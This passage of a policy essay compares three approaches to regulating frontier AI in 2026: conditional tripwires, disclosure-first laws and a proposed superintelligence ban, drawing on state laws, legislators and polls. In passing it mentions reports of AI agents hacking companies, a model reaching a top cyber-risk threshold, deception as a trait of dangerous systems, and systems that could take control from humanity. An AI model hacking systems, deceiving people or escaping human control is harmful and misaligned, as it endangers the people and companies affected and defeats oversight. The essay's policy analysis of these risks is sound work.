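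The export control directive of June 2026 was also an executive decision, without a new vote on frontier AI. Two examples do not establish a pattern, but they suggest that a legislature may find it easier to give an agency a general power than to write the limit itself. In SB 53, California's legislators were unwilling to delegate even the law's scope, and removed a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered.

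### The case for a tripwire

Someone who favors tripwires could accept all of this and still think they are the most promising route. Karnofsky argues that people can agree on a condition without agreeing on when it will occur, and that argument does not depend on what two governors did. The state laws also supply part of what a tripwire needs, since large developers must describe their thresholds, tests and reviews before release. A legislature could turn these into a real limit by forbidding release above a threshold until an approved auditor confirms that the safeguards work. In the example, that clause would keep the model off the market until the filters were ready.

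The approach also fits how governments have treated other technologies. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that government had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards rather than banning them or taking "a hands-off approach", according to the Daily Herald. The summer's break-ins may have made stronger safeguards easier to pass. In September, the lead sponsors of the three state laws called reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

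Critics can reply that the extra clause is very close to what Newsom and Hochul refused to sign. The clause would also give developers a reason to raise their thresholds before it took effect, unless the state set the thresholds itself. The state would then have to know which test results should stop a release, and the companies themselves have found that such results can be ambiguous.

A conditional limit may also gain legal force after a model has met its condition. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold in the company's framework, four months before New York's law takes effect and sixteen months before Illinois requires a framework.

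### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of this route, such as the American Enterprise Institute, doubt that detailed rules can keep up with AI. A threshold written into law might be out of date within a year, while a developer can update its own commitments and still answer to the state if it breaks them. Meanwhile, officials learn what the companies test for and which promises they keep.

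Some evidence suggests that disclosure can lead to stronger rules. Illinois required audits about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, using California's text as the base. In Michigan, Republican state representative Sarah Lightner introduced a frontier AI bill in 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It would also require outside audits, but according to CSIS, it was not close to passing in mid-2026.

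The weakness of this approach is that disclosure can come too late. In the example, the public may learn about the dangerous model only on the day the company releases it. SB 53 did not even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Disclosure gives a state evidence for a later law but does little to stop a catastrophe in the meantime.

There is also no guarantee that a later law will follow. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute describes California's 2025 rules on companion chatbots as a settlement "in favour of disclosures", combined with remedies after harm. A stricter bill would have allowed the state to keep such chatbots from minors unless they were proven safe. The law that passed instead requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, although it also prohibits sexually explicit conversations with known minors.

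### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban think both of these approaches could act too late. In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. Sanders quoted the statement in a draft bill the following March (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

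They argue that the developer of a system that could take control away from humanity should have to show that it is safe before building it. A tripwire permits development until a test reveals a danger. This works only if people can still stop the system at that point, and with such a system the first clear evidence might come too late for anyone to respond. Casar also told reporters, according to Roll Call, that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

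Some people who work on the models agree. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome on the current path.

In October 2026, the polling center AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures show widespread concern, but they don't measure support for a ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might be satisfied with audits and an off switch.

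To enforce a ban, an official would also have to decide whether a system exceeds human cognitive ability, which is no easier than deciding whether it has crossed a biological threshold. OpenAI's o3 outperformed most expert virologists, but few people would have called it superintelligent. If the department interpreted the Sanders bill broadly, it might outlaw many existing models, since the bill's precursor characteristics include the capacity to deceive humans. Under a narrow interpretation, it might identify a superintelligent system only after somebody had built one. The pause and the approval requirement would be easier to enforce, because the government could apply them to any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

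Other countries might also continue developing AI during an American pause. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the week its sponsors unveiled it, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

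The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concerns, did not endorse the ban either. It praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, though, he had also called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to end what he saw as reckless competition.
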